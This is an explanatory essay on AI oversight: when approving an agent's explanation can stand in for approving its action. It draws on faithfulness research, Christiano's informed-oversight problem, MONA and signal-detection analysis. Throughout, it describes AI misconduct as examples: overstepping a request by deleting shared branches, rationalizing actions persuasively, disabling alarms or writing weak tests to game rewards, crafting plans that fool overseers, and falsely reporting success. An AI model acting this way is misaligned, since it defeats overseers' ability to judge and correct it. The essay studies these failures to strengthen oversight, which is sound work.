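# Approving an AI's explanation as a substitute for approving its action

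## What does it mean to approve an explanation instead of an action?

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks as well as answering questions. It may run commands, edit files, send messages or spend money on someone's behalf. Some of the mistakes agents make are hard to undo, so developers often have the agent propose an action and wait for permission. The overseer is the person or system that decides whether to give permission. This is often the user who set the task, but it can also be a second AI model.

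In action approval, an overseer judges an AI's action and its likely effects, and approves the action because they are acceptable. In explanation approval, the overseer approves the action because they judge the explanation that comes with it to be good. An explanation is any account an AI gives of why it acts or answers as it does. It is also a justification if it is meant to show that the action is right.

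Most real approvals are partly of the explanation and partly of the action. An overseer may read the explanation, glance at the command and run one quick check. Approval of the explanation dominates if the overseer would also have approved a worse action that came with exactly the same explanation.

### An agent deletes some branches

Software teams keep their code in a shared store. A branch is a separate line of work within it, where a programmer can try something without disturbing everyone else. When the work is finished, the team merges the branch, which copies its changes into the main line, and the branch is no longer needed. Each programmer has local branches on a personal machine, and the team has another set on a shared server.

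*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article by Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, describes a case adapted from an internal log of agent misbehavior. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches." The agent listed the branches on the shared server, wrote a pattern to select some of them, and issued a command to delete those. Anthropic thinks an overseer should block this command because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches.

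Now suppose the agent stops before deleting anything and asks for approval. It gives three reasons: the team has already merged these branches, nobody uses them any more, and the user's request covers them.

Those reasons matter a good deal because the command that deletes a branch on the server doesn't check for unmerged work. Tower's *How to Delete Fully Merged Branches* explains that Git, the program most teams use to manage branches, does check local branches, and its ordinary delete command refuses to remove one that contains unmerged work. On the server, the agent's word that the branches are merged takes the place of that check. "Irreversible" may be a little strong, since GitHub's *Deleting and restoring branches in a pull request* describes how to restore a branch that went through the site's formal merging process. But not every branch goes through that process, and someone has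 to notice that a branch is missing before they can restore it.

### Plausible, faithful, sound

The agent's explanation is plausible if it convinces its reader, so plausibility depends on the reader as well as the text. A newcomer may accept that nobody uses the branches, but a colleague who opened one yesterday would not.

An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the action. Suppose the agent chose the branches because their names contained "old" or "tmp", and added the claim that they were merged only when it wrote the request for approval. Then the explanation is a post-hoc rationalization, a reason constructed after the decision, even if every branch on the list turns out to be merged.

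A justification is sound if its premises are true and support its conclusion. Logicians use the word more strictly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines a sound deductive argument as one that has true premises and a form that makes a false conclusion impossible when the premises are true. Practical justifications rarely meet that standard. For example, the fact that a branch is merged and unused is a reason to delete it, but doesn't guarantee that deleting it is right.

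The distinction between plausible and faithful explanations comes from research on interpreting AI models. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define plausibility as how convincing an interpretation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. They describe a design in which one component makes a decision and another, trained on examples of the desired explanations, writes the explanation for it. The training rewards text that resembles a good explanation but does not tie it to what the first component did. They give the example of a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, they write, that may be the worst outcome of all.

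Readers cannot fix this by reading more carefully. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that a person who understood the model well enough to recognize a faithful explanation would not have needed one. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, gives the example of two coding agents that produce the same summary: "I resolved the merge conflict by keeping the newer version." The summary is a true account from one agent, but from the other it is a gloss that heads off questions. Telling them apart requires evidence from outside the summary, including the record of what changed and why the newer version was the right one to keep. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats the problem as unsolved for current language models, whose explanations can be fluent and persuasive while missing the computations that shaped the output.

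An explanation can also be sound without being faithful, or faithful without being sound. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes the researcher Camburu's warning against confusing a faithful explanation with one that gives correct grounds for the answer. Philosophers make a similar distinction about people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates normative reasons, which count in favor of an action, from motivating reasons, for which someone actually acts. Its example is a corrupt Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason to have it, but she introduces it to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. If she defends the tax by citing obesity, her justification is sound but unfaithful. If an agent accurately reports that it deleted the branches because their names looked old, its explanation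 is faithful but the reason is poor.

None of the three properties settles whether the action is good. This is less obvious for soundness than for plausibility, but even a real reason can be outweighed by another. Suppose that the branches are merged, that nobody uses them and that the request does cover them, but that the company has promised an auditor to keep every branch until the end of the year, and the agent doesn't know this. Its explanation is then plausible, faithful and, in the everyday sense, sound, but the deletion is still a mistake because the explanation omits the promise, which should have decided the matter.

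The word "good" also needs clarifying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a case from the philosopher Judith Thomson in which flipping a light switch at home will, through a freak coincidence, badly burn a neighbor. One ought not to flip the switch given all the facts, but flipping it is fine given what anyone could have known. An overseer has to give approval before the results are known, so the second standard is fairer. By that standard, an action is good if a careful look at the facts available at the time would support it. The promise to the auditor is one of those facts, because somebody could have asked about it.

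### Four ways the deletion could go

In the first case, the action and the explanation are both good. The agent compared each branch with the main line, confirmed that colleagues had finished with them, and asked the user whether "old branches" included those on the server, and it reports all this accurately. Approving either the action or the explanation gives the right answer.

The same harmless deletion could instead come with a bad explanation, in which the agent writes only that the branches "look temporary" or that the user must have approved something like this earlier. An overseer who goes by the explanation will refuse, and the unneeded branches will stay. In an old legal joke, which the quotation site WIST (2021) traces to an 1867 book about lawyers, the judge Lord Mansfield advises a new colonial governor to decide promptly and never give reasons: "Your decisions may be right,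 but your reasons are sure to be wrong."

Approving an explanation is dangerous when the agent gives convincing reasons for a bad deletion. Perhaps one of the branches holds a colleague's unfinished work, or the user never meant the server, and the agent still offers its three reasons. Anthropic lists honest mistakes among the causes of dangerous actions, including an agent mistaking someone else's branch for its own. Such an agent can report its reasoning faithfully and be wrong. It may also produce what Anthropic calls persuasive rationalizations, such as the assurance that a target is "definitely agent-owned," which look the same to a busy overseer as a faithful report.

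The command can also differ from the explanation. The stated policy, "delete merged branches," may be sensible while the pattern in the command also matches a few unmerged ones. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues more generally that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error in how the agent carries it out.

Finally, an explanation may reveal that a deletion is bad. For example, the agent writes that several branches belong to other people, that it could not tell whether they were merged, and that it assumed they were abandoned because nobody had touched them for a month. A reader who saw only the command might have approved it. The reader can reject it after seeing the explanation, which is faithful to the agent's reasoning and shows that the reasoning is unsound. Cases like this are the best argument for asking agents to explain themselves.

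Going by the explanation therefore works in two of these cases and fails in the other two, and one failure is more harmful than the other. Refusing a harmless cleanup wastes a few minutes, while approving one whose explanation is convincing but mistaken may destroy a colleague's work. How well explanation approval works depends on how often each case comes up and on how well the reviewer can use the explanation to tell good actions from bad, which researchers can measure.

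An explanation does not strictly have to be faithful to help an overseer judge an action. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words supposedly behind each of its answers. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. The highlights are false every time, yet users would do better with them because they would learn to distrust an answer "explained" by commas. An overseer could in principle rely on untrue explanations as long as the convincing ones accompanied the good actions, but it is unclear whether anything ensures that they do.

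### Why overseers settle for explanations

The most ordinary reason to settle for approving an explanation instead of an action is lack of time. Claude Code by default asks its user before running commands or changing files, and Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of these prompts. Most of the proposals may be fine, so that figure alone does not prove carelessness. But Anthropic also describes approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the job is close to unmanageable because agents generate actions and text faster than a person can meaningfully review them, and the person must keep the agent's goals, plan and past steps in mind at every decision.

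People under that pressure look for something shorter to judge. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced software developers, 12 of them from the researchers' own company, about how they supervise coding agents. Several treated the agent's plan as a faithful proxy for its work. "I just look at the plan," one said, adding that what the agent did in between didn't interest them. A plan is not quite an explanation, but approving either in place of the work has the same weakness, which is that the work may not match it. *From Plan to Action* (2026), a study of agents that fix software bugs, notes that an agent may skip steps of the plan it was given, for instance by going straight to a repair without first writing a test that reproduces the bug.

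Reviewers can also lack the expertise to judge an action themselves. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that with an unfamiliar code library "I usually will have to trust the model." Another had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that they "looked legit." More time would not have helped much. Lumbroso describes relying on AI more deliberately, having AI systems build an entire mobile app in a language he never read. He could test whether the app did what he wanted, and the systems gave a reason for each technical choice. He could read and question those reasons, but someone else would have had to verify them.

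Some consequences of an action also appear only later. For example, nobody may miss a deleted branch until a colleague returns from leave. On the podcast AXRP (2025), the researcher David Lindner described a training method designed for this problem. At each step, the AI receives one reward for results so far and another for how sensible humans think its action is in the long term, so human judgment substitutes for consequences nobody can observe yet. Paul Christiano's earlier idea of approval-directed agents, which choose whatever action their overseer would rate most highly, also relies on judgment made before the outcome is known. A person who must rate an action in advance will naturally want to hear the reasons for it.

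An overseer can't rely on waiting for the outcome and then asking the agent how it went. In the tests in *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026), the agent almost always reported success, whether its solution was right or wrong. If the action cannot be undone, a report afterwards also comes too late for the overseer to stop it.

### The question, and three remedies

So overseers will go on approving explanations, at least some of the time. To do so safely, they need to know when a good explanation makes it likely enough that the action is good, given how much harm a mistake could do.

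One response is to hide the explanation from the approver. Anthropic's auto mode has a second model decide whether to approve the agent's actions. It removes the agent's own messages first, so the second model receives the user's request and the action the agent is about to run, but not the agent's argument for it. This returns to approving the action itself, and the approver can miss problems that the explanation would have exposed.

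Another is to check it. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, break an agent's explanation into specific claims, which a server compares with facts it holds independently. For the branches, a server could check whether the main line already contains each branch's changes, but it would find it much harder to establish what the user meant by "old."

The last is to have someone look for flaws in the justification before the overseer decides. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a weaker judge. The system arguing against the deletion would have a strong incentive to bring up the colleague's unfinished work or the promise to the auditor, if it could find out about them.

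## Why would an overseer ask an AI to explain its actions?

An overseer would ask an AI to explain a proposed action because the AI may know something about it that the overseer doesn't. An overseer who knew everything the AI knew could judge the action without an explanation. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, encountered the problem of an AI knowing more than its overseer while working out how an AI might act on a person's approval instead of pursuing a goal.

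### An agent that does what its overseer would approve

In a December 2014 essay, Christiano describes a human, Hugh, and an AI, Arthur. Whenever Arthur has to act, it estimates how Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano calls such an agent approval-directed. A goal-directed agent would instead look for the action that best served some outcome, whether or not Hugh could see why.

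Christiano expected approval-directed agents to cope better with their makers' mistakes. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to conceal the error, because its makers would otherwise correct it. If Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur does mediocre work, and Hugh will probably notice. But the approach also limits performance. Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both of them, so it would reject a winning sacrifice in chess if Hugh thought the move was a blunder.

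Another of Christiano's examples shows why Arthur might need to explain itself. Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. It thinks there is a 1% chance that the bridge will collapse, and that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. Suppose Hugh always rates the best action 1 and every other action 0. Crossing then has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour has 0.01, so Arthur drives onto the bridge. Hugh could prevent this by rating the detour at, say, 0.999 whether or not the bridge is safe, since the detour takes only a little longer. But if he knows the bridge is safe, he has no obvious reason to rate a pointless detour so highly unless he realizes that Arthur thinks the bridge might collapse. He can rate Arthur's options more usefully if he knows what Arthur is thinking and why.

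Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents* turns the idea into a procedure a programmer could write down. 99% of the time, the system takes whatever action its main learning program proposes. Otherwise, a second program decides whether to challenge the proposal. If it does, a human overseer scores the proposal as good or bad, with help from AI assistants, and also scores the challenge. The main program learns from these scores and chooses every action as if the overseer were about to score it.

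The procedure requires AI systems that can explain their choices almost as well as they make them, and rigorously enough to separate correct actions from incorrect ones. Arbital calls this "a tall order" and gives the example of a drone. Developers can train a program to fly one by rewarding good flights, but it is much harder to build a program that can tell a human why a particular motor adjustment was right for a particular situation.

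If an AI builds a drone and the overseer can safely watch it fly, the overseer may not need the AI to explain the motors. Explanations matter more when the overseer cannot tell whether the AI has succeeded, or cannot wait for the result because the task takes too long. They also matter when a trial run would give the AI a chance to interfere with the evaluation.

### The informed oversight problem

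Christiano calls the underlying difficulty the informed oversight problem. A system A receives an input *x* and produces an output *y*. The output has a true value, *U(x, y)*, which nobody can observe directly. An overseer B looks at *x* and *y* and gives its estimate of *U(x, y)* as a score. Training then adjusts A so that its outputs earn higher scores.

If B's estimates are accurate, training pushes A toward good outputs. But B may not notice that one output is much worse than another. If B gives both the same score, training doesn't push A away from the worse one. If the worse output is easier to produce, or looks slightly better to B, A may learn to prefer it.

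Christiano's example is an AI, A, that produces original art. The overseer, B, has to judge how good a painting is, which depends partly on whether A copied it, and the painting itself may not show that. If A consulted a store of images while it worked, B can check which ones it looked at. But A may instead have absorbed another artist's work during training. The information is then somewhere in the millions of numbers that make up the model, and B has no record to inspect. B could be the better art critic and still miss the plagiarism because A has information that B lacks.

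The stakes are higher when the task is to protect a computer network. Suppose the network's owner rewards an AI whenever it looks as though nobody has attacked. The AI could earn that reward either by stopping attackers or by disabling the alarms. The owner might see every command the AI issues and still not recognize the one that disables the alarms. To oversee the AI properly, in Christiano's sense, the owner would need to be able to learn everything the AI knows about how good a proposed action is.

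### Why not refuse what the overseer cannot understand?

A skeptical commenter on Christiano's work on rewards suggested that the overseer simply give a low rating to any action whose rationale the overseer can't see. This would limit the AI to the overseer's level, but Christiano already planned to raise that level over time by giving the overseer AI assistants. If low ratings were not enough, the AI could output an explanation with each action to help the overseer judge it.

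Christiano thought that giving low ratings to unexplained actions would put an AI at too great a disadvantage. Some actions work well in practice even though it is very hard to discover why, and he suspected that intelligent human behavior depends heavily on such actions. An AI that had to avoid them would lose out to less cautious systems. Better assistants might eventually explain today's puzzling actions, but by then the AI would have found more sophisticated ones that the assistants could not explain.

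He also saw two problems with the hints. An overseer sometimes needs help to see why an action is bad, and an AI seeking approval for it may not supply that help. (A second AI could do so by arguing against the action.) The AI may also have learned something from complicated regularities in a great deal of training data, and a hint may not convey it. For example, a model might have learned from millions of past network connections that a certain pattern of traffic usually precedes an attack, but be unable to reduce this to a few reasons that a person could assess.

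Saunders's *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* examines an idea of Christiano's for discouraging explanations that leave out bad news. Training would reward the AI for the sum of the overseer's evaluation of the action and a measure of how informative the explanation is about it. This can fail when a good explanation lowers the evaluation. Suppose an overseer would rate a deletion of files 0.9 without knowing that a colleague still uses them and 0.3 after learning it, and that mentioning the colleague adds 0.2 to the informativeness score. Mentioning the colleague would then lower the total reward by 0.4, so the AI would get more reward by leaving that out. Weighting informativeness more than three times as heavily would reverse this, but with a large enough weight, a bad action with a lot to disclose could receive more reward than a good action with little to disclose.

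The commenter next asked why the AI could not explain an action by saying that it has worked before and pointing the overseer to the record. The commenter suggested that if the overseer lacked the AI's experience, access to the same training data might help. Christiano replied that an action can appear to have worked when the AI knows that it did not, as with the disabled alarms. He added that the data might not help either, because the overseer might not learn everything from it that the AI had learned.

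He also doubted that anyone could follow a rule of accepting only actions they understand. Any real action has many consequences, and the overseer foresees only some of them, so no real action is fully understood.

The commenter then asked whether overseers could consider how much they would approve of the action if they had thought of it themselves. The commenter admitted that overseers would sometimes miss a bad consequence, but said people also miss consequences of their own plans. Christiano thought the cases differed because people who work out a sophisticated plan themselves usually understand why it should work, whereas training may find an action that looks good to the overseer for reasons nobody has examined. He allowed that people could run the same risk if they found their plans by a very powerful search.

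Toward the end, Christiano weakened this contrast by conceding that overseers sometimes expect an action to go well only because similar actions have gone well before. He thought this kind of reasoning was too important to give up. The commenter replied that the danger then exists even without an AI. A person with a faulty attack detector might try several defenses, find one that happens to fool the detector, and use it more and more. This criticism of the contrast seems right to me, but it does not make the hints safe. It means that human judgment has the same weakness, and an AI that tries far more actions against the same detector is more likely to find the ones that fool it.

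### Good actions that nobody can explain

The exchange leaves overseers with a dilemma, which Christiano illustrates with an AI that designs a particle accelerator. The AI recommends a design and supports it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. If the overseers reject the design, they give up both it and every other good idea they can't understand. If they approve it and wait to see what happens, they are no longer judging the action in advance.

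Asking for a simpler argument does not necessarily help, because a bad design can come with a simple argument too. If the AI has a simple argument that is also sound, the overseers should welcome it. But another participant in the discussion imagined an AI that searches for plans that serve a malicious purpose, keeps only those that would look good to the overseer with an ordinary explanation, and outputs the plan and the explanation together. Refusing confusing actions would not stop this AI, because its actions would not be confusing.

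The skeptical commenter replied that training should replace such an AI with a similar one that cared a little less about the malicious purpose and a little more about looking good, since that one would earn higher ratings. The answer was that training in practice is not guaranteed to find the best-rated AI. The commenter separately worried that training hard enough for looking good would eventually find flaws in the overseer's own judgment. So even the side that favored explanations did not think them safe under unlimited pressure to win approval.

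Overseers might try to escape the dilemma by relying on the AI's record. Christiano discusses this using the example of Srinivasa Ramanujan, a mathematician famous for reaching results by intuition. Someone who had proved many of the theorems that Ramanujan's intuition suggested might reasonably trust it about an unproved theorem. An overseer might likewise trust an AI whose unexplained recommendations had always turned out well.

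Two hypotheses fit such a record equally well. The AI's recommendations may be good in general, or only where somebody can check them. Both hypotheses predict success in every checked case, so a run of successes doesn't change the odds between them. An overseer who thought the general hypothesis four times as likely at the outset should still think it only four times as likely after a thousand successful checks. Christiano thinks an overseer may reasonably start out favoring the general hypothesis, which is simpler. This argument works less well for an AI that gives good recommendations to earn trust it means to exploit later, since that AI would produce the same record.

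Another option is to oversee how the AI thinks as well as what it proposes. Christiano suggested that Arthur's internal steps could be approval-directed, so that Arthur would carry out a calculation only if Hugh would approve of it. Hugh would presumably disapprove of a search for mistakes in his own ratings. Arbital gives the similar example of an AI that looks for unknown security flaws to get maximal approval. An overseer with insight into the AI's reasoning could object to the search before it found anything. However, this requires more than an explanation, because the overseer needs access to the AI's actual reasoning. One critic also suspected that it would only move Hugh's errors from his ratings of actions to his ratings of thoughts.

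### Approving one step at a time

Approval of single actions has since become part of a training method called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, or MONA (Google DeepMind, 2025), which David Lindner described on the podcast AXRP. MONA addresses reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high reward in a way its developers did not intend. It is aimed particularly at hacks that take several steps to set up.

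Suppose an AI first writes the tests for a program and then writes the program, and its developers reward it when the program passes. In ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by rewarding its behavior, the credit for an action at step *t* includes the rewards that follow:

*r*ₜ + *r*ₜ₊₁ + *r*ₜ₊₂ + …

Here *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*. Writing feeble tests earns nothing at first, but it makes the later reward easier to get, so training reinforces it. MONA cuts off the later rewards and puts the overseer's judgment in their place:

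*r*ₜ + approval of the action at step *t*

The optimization is myopic, meaning that no later reward counts toward the action, but the overseer rates the action by what it seems likely to lead to. An overseer who sees that the AI has written weak tests will probably rate them poorly, and the AI gains nothing at this step from passing them easily later.

The method is useful because the overseer does not have to recognize the hack. Lindner said on AXRP that if the human doesn't understand how a plan leads to reward hacking, training will not encourage the plan by default. The host, Daniel Filan, compared the early steps of such a plan to investments. Tampering with a reward brings more reward only later, and the setup is unlikely to earn much in the step where it happens, unless the overseer mistakes it for something valuable.

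MONA can discourage good plans in the same way. If the overseer cannot see why an early step is worthwhile, the step earns little approval, and its later success no longer counts. MONA therefore protects against unnoticed bad actions but loses some good ones that nobody can explain. Developers could try to recover the good ones by letting the AI argue for each step, but the overseer's approval would then depend partly on the argument, and training would reward whatever arguments raised it.

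## When is a convincing explanation evidence of a good action?

A convincing explanation is evidence that an action is good only to the extent that good actions get convincing explanations more often than bad ones do. If an AI argued equally well for good and bad actions, its arguments wouldn't help an overseer tell them apart.

### A thousand actions

In a hypothetical example, an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 100 of which are bad. It gives convincing explanations for 95% of the good actions and 50% of the bad ones.

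| | Convincing explanation | Unconvincing explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good actions | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Bad actions | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 905 | 95 | 1,000 |

An overseer who approves every action with a convincing explanation approves 905 actions, including 50 bad ones. The chance that an action is bad falls from 10% to 5.5%, but half of the bad actions are still approved. The overseer learns more from an unconvincing explanation. Of the 95 actions with unconvincing explanations, 50 are bad, so the chance that such an action is bad rises from 10% to 53%.

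Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer. It is simplest to state in odds, here the number of good actions for each bad one:

odds after a convincing explanation = odds before × (share of good actions with a convincing explanation ÷ share of bad actions with one)

In the example this is 9 × (0.95 ÷ 0.50) = 17.1. The ratio in brackets, 1.9, is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strong the evidence is. A ratio of 1 means the explanation is no evidence. The starting odds matter too. If half of the agent's proposals were bad, 34% of the actions with convincing explanations would be bad.

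*Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026), a paper about convincing but false results in science, argues that the strength of the evidence depends mostly on the bottom half of the ratio, which here is the share of bad actions that the agent explains convincingly. The top half, the share of good actions it explains convincingly, cannot go above 1 and is often close to it already. If the agent explained every good action convincingly, the share of convincingly explained actions that are bad would fall only from 5.5% to 5.3%. If it gave convincing explanations for 5% of the bad actions instead of 50%, that share would fall to 0.6%.

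Their main example is software that reconstructs the image a person is looking at from the person's brain activity. Suppose that 95% of genuine reconstructions look realistic, but so do 90% of spurious ones, because the image generator makes realistic pictures whatever the brain activity. The ratio of these two rates is only 1.06, so realism is almost worthless as evidence that a reconstruction is genuine. A harder test of the same pictures is to use each one to pick the true image out of 100 candidates. If genuine reconstructions pass 90% of the time and spurious ones pass 1% of the time, the ratio is 90. An overseer who asks only whether an explanation sounds right may be using something like the first test, since a language model can make most things sound right.

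Kamitani and Shirakawa point out that once the facts have been gathered, polishing an explanation cannot add information about whether the claim is true. Clearer wording may help a reader take in what is already there, but it can also make the explanation of a bad action more convincing. Having an AI write several explanations and submit the best one has the same effect.

An explanation with many reasons can also look stronger than it is if those reasons aren't independent. The strengths of independent pieces of evidence multiply. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. Judging by only one of their results, a flagged patient has a 6.5% chance of having the disease. If both flag the patient and their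 errors are independent, the chance is 83.1%.

An agent's reasons are often not independent. If it has mistaken a colleague's branch for its own, that one mistake may lead it to say that the branch is unused, that nobody will miss it and that the user meant to include it. Suppose an overseer in the first example reads two convincing reasons and gives each a ratio of 1.9. The chance of a bad action then seems to be 3%. But if the second reason is convincing whenever the first one is, the chance is still 5.5%.

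### Telling good from bad, and being ready to accept

In practice, reviewers consider both the action and how convincing its explanation is, then reach one decision. The explanation can change that decision by helping them tell good actions from bad ones, or by making them more willing to accept any action.

Signal detection theory separates these two effects. Psychologists have used it to study tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose using it to study how well people catch an AI's errors. The theory models a reviewer as giving each action a suspicion score and rejecting every action that scores above some cutoff. Bad actions get higher scores on average, but their scores overlap with those of good actions, so any cutoff produces some mistakes.

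Discriminability, written d′, is the distance between the average scores of the two groups. The decision criterion, c, describes where the reviewer puts the cutoff. Researchers calculate both from the shares of actions the reviewer rejects:

d′ = z(share of bad actions rejected) − z(share of good actions rejected)

c = ½ × [z(share of bad actions rejected) + z(share of good actions rejected)]

z(*p*) is the point on the standard normal curve, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, that has a share *p* of the area under the curve to its left. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, and shares below a half give negative numbers. A higher d′ means that the reviewer tells good from bad better, and a lower c means that they accept more readily.

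Suppose a reviewer without explanations rejects 60% of bad actions and 20% of good ones. z(0.60) is 0.2533 and z(0.20) is −0.8416, so d′ is 1.09 and c is −0.29. With explanations, the reviewer rejects 45% of bad actions and 10% of good ones. For the same 1,000 proposals as before, the results are:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| d′ | 1.09 | 1.16 |
| c | −0.29 | −0.70 |
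| Good actions wrongly blocked | 180 | 90 |
| Bad actions let through | 40 | 55 |
| Correct decisions | 78% | 85.5% |

The reviewer is much more willing to accept proposals but hardly any better at telling good ones from bad. Accuracy rises by 7.5 percentage points because most proposals are good, so a reviewer who accepts more of everything is right more often. The number of bad actions that get through also rises by more than a third. Accuracy is a poor measure here because a reviewer who approved everything without looking would be right 90% of the time but would stop no bad actions.

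Cai, Wang and colleagues (*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, 2026) measured a shift like this one in AI judges, and Benk and Miller (*Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, 2026) measured one in people. However, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (*Beyond Accuracy*, 2026) found that more detailed accounts made some AI overseers reject more.

### When a bad action costs more than six good ones

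Whether explanations help the hypothetical reviewer depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. The explanations save 90 good actions from being blocked but let 15 more bad ones through. They do net harm if approving a bad action is more than six times as harmful as blocking a good one (90 ÷ 15 = 6).

If refusing a harmless cleanup wastes five minutes, for example, the explanations are worth having only if a bad deletion wastes less than half an hour on average. Deleting a colleague's work could easily waste more than that.

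The threshold of six applies only when 10% of proposals are bad. If 1% were bad, and explanations changed the reviewer's rejection rates in the same way, they would do net harm only if approving a bad action were more than 66 times as harmful as blocking a good one. If half were bad, the threshold would be two-thirds. The same explanations could therefore be worth showing for a reliable agent but not for an unreliable one.

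Being readier to accept is not a mistake in itself. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models people who take advice from an AI, and finds that accepting more of it helps when the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt when it is less accurate. The right criterion depends on how often proposals are bad and what each kind of mistake costs. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, give a formula for the expected value of any cutoff. If the suspicion scores of good and bad actions follow normal curves of equal width, the best criterion is

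c = ln(*k* × *b* ÷ *g*) ÷ d′

where ln is the natural logarithm, *k* is the cost of a bad action relative to a blocked good one, and *b* and *g* are the shares of bad and good proposals.

We can also use the formula in reverse, to find the ratio of harms that would justify a reviewer's criterion. Without explanations, the invented reviewer's criterion is best if approving a bad action is about 6.5 times as harmful as blocking a good one. With explanations, the reviewer's criterion is best if the ratio is about 4. The reviewer now acts as though bad actions were less harmful, even though the explanations haven't reduced the harm.

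### How much is an explanation worth?

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) value an explanation by how much it improves decisions. They start with an ideal reasoner who knows all the relevant probabilities and always chooses the option with the best expected result. A piece of information is worth how much better this reasoner does with it than without it.

Information that cannot change the decision is therefore worth nothing. In the first example, suppose the overseer has only the explanations to go on, and approving a bad action is five times as harmful as blocking a good one. Without explanations, the best policy is to approve everything, for a total loss of 500 (100 bad actions at 5 each). Approving only actions with convincing explanations reduces the loss to 295 (50 bad actions at 5 each, plus 45 blocked good ones at 1 each), so the explanations are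 worth 205. If approving a bad action is instead 20 times as harmful, the best policy is to block everything whether or not the explanations are convincing, so they are worth nothing even though they are still evidence.

Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation computed only from an AI's input and output adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has both, because the reasoner would already have drawn every useful conclusion from them. So an ideal overseer with the complete history of every branch could ignore the agent's explanation if the agent based it on that history.

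Real overseers are not ideal, which is why explanations might help them. They may perceive the evidence imprecisely, and an explanation can direct them to the part that matters. Or they may understand the evidence but choose badly under time pressure, and an explanation can help them judge whether the AI is likely to be right. However, Guo and colleagues note that someone who knows nothing about how the evidence or the AI's answers relate to the truth has no basis for assessing an explanation. That person would need more direct information, such as the probability that the AI is correct.

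The proof does not cover an AI that knows something the overseer doesn't, the case that led Christiano to want explanations. Such an AI's explanation can contain information that is new even to an ideal reasoner. But the overseer then has to decide whether to believe it, and the likelihood ratio matters again.

An explanation can also make decisions worse. Amin and colleagues consider a person who made the best use of their own information before receiving an AI's advice. They prove that, for common measures of error such as squared error, the net effect of the advice on that person is the value of the new information minus a penalty for misusing it. The penalty is zero for an ideal reasoner, so the advice never hurts them, but other people can lose more by misusing the advice than they gain from it. For example, a person might count the same evidence twice, once when they see it themselves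 and again when the AI repeats it.

The invented reviewer shows how useful information can still do harm. Suppose approving a bad action does 10 times as much harm as blocking a good one. The reviewer's mistakes then do 580 units of harm without explanations and 640 with them. If the reviewer used the best criterion for each condition, the totals would be about 553 without explanations and 534 with them. The explanations contain a little useful information, but they also make the reviewer too ready to approve, which does more harm than the information could prevent.

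### Why explanations helped in one study and not in another

Guo and colleagues used their method to reanalyze two earlier experiments in which an AI helped people classify text. They estimated how much an ideal reasoner could gain from the text, how much of that gain people missed without explanations, and how much people improved with them.

In one experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Without explanations, their decisions captured only about a fifth of the possible gain. All three kinds of explanation helped. Highlighting the words that most influenced the AI raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8.

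Highlighting random words raised accuracy by 7 points. Random highlights contain no information about which reviews are fake, so their content can't explain the improvement. Perhaps people read more carefully, or followed the AI's prediction more often. The uncertainty ranges for random and real highlights overlap (3 to 10 points and 7 to 13 points), so it is unclear how much the real highlights added. An experimenter who tested only real highlights might have credited their content with the whole improvement.

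In the other experiment, people judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive or negative. The researchers tried four kinds of explanation, including some written by experts, and each had an average effect between a loss of 2 percentage points and a gain of 1. Guo and colleagues found that the explanations contained almost nothing useful that people's own decisions did not already reflect. They argue that a pilot study without explanations would have predicted this.

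People in both experiments had the whole text in front of them, an important advantage over people approving an agent's actions. The results support the idea that explanations help most where people do badly alone, but they do not show that people can recognize a bad explanation when they can't see the evidence.

An explanation can also contain useful information that its reader fails to use. Guo and colleagues had an AI model stand in for a human auditor and judge whether another model had been trained on toxic comments. The explanations described patterns that researchers had extracted from inside the audited model. Three patterns contained nearly all the information an ideal reasoner would need, but they raised the stand-in's accuracy by only 2 percentage points. Five patterns raised it by 4 points, still far short of what was possible.

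### What a useful explanation has to do

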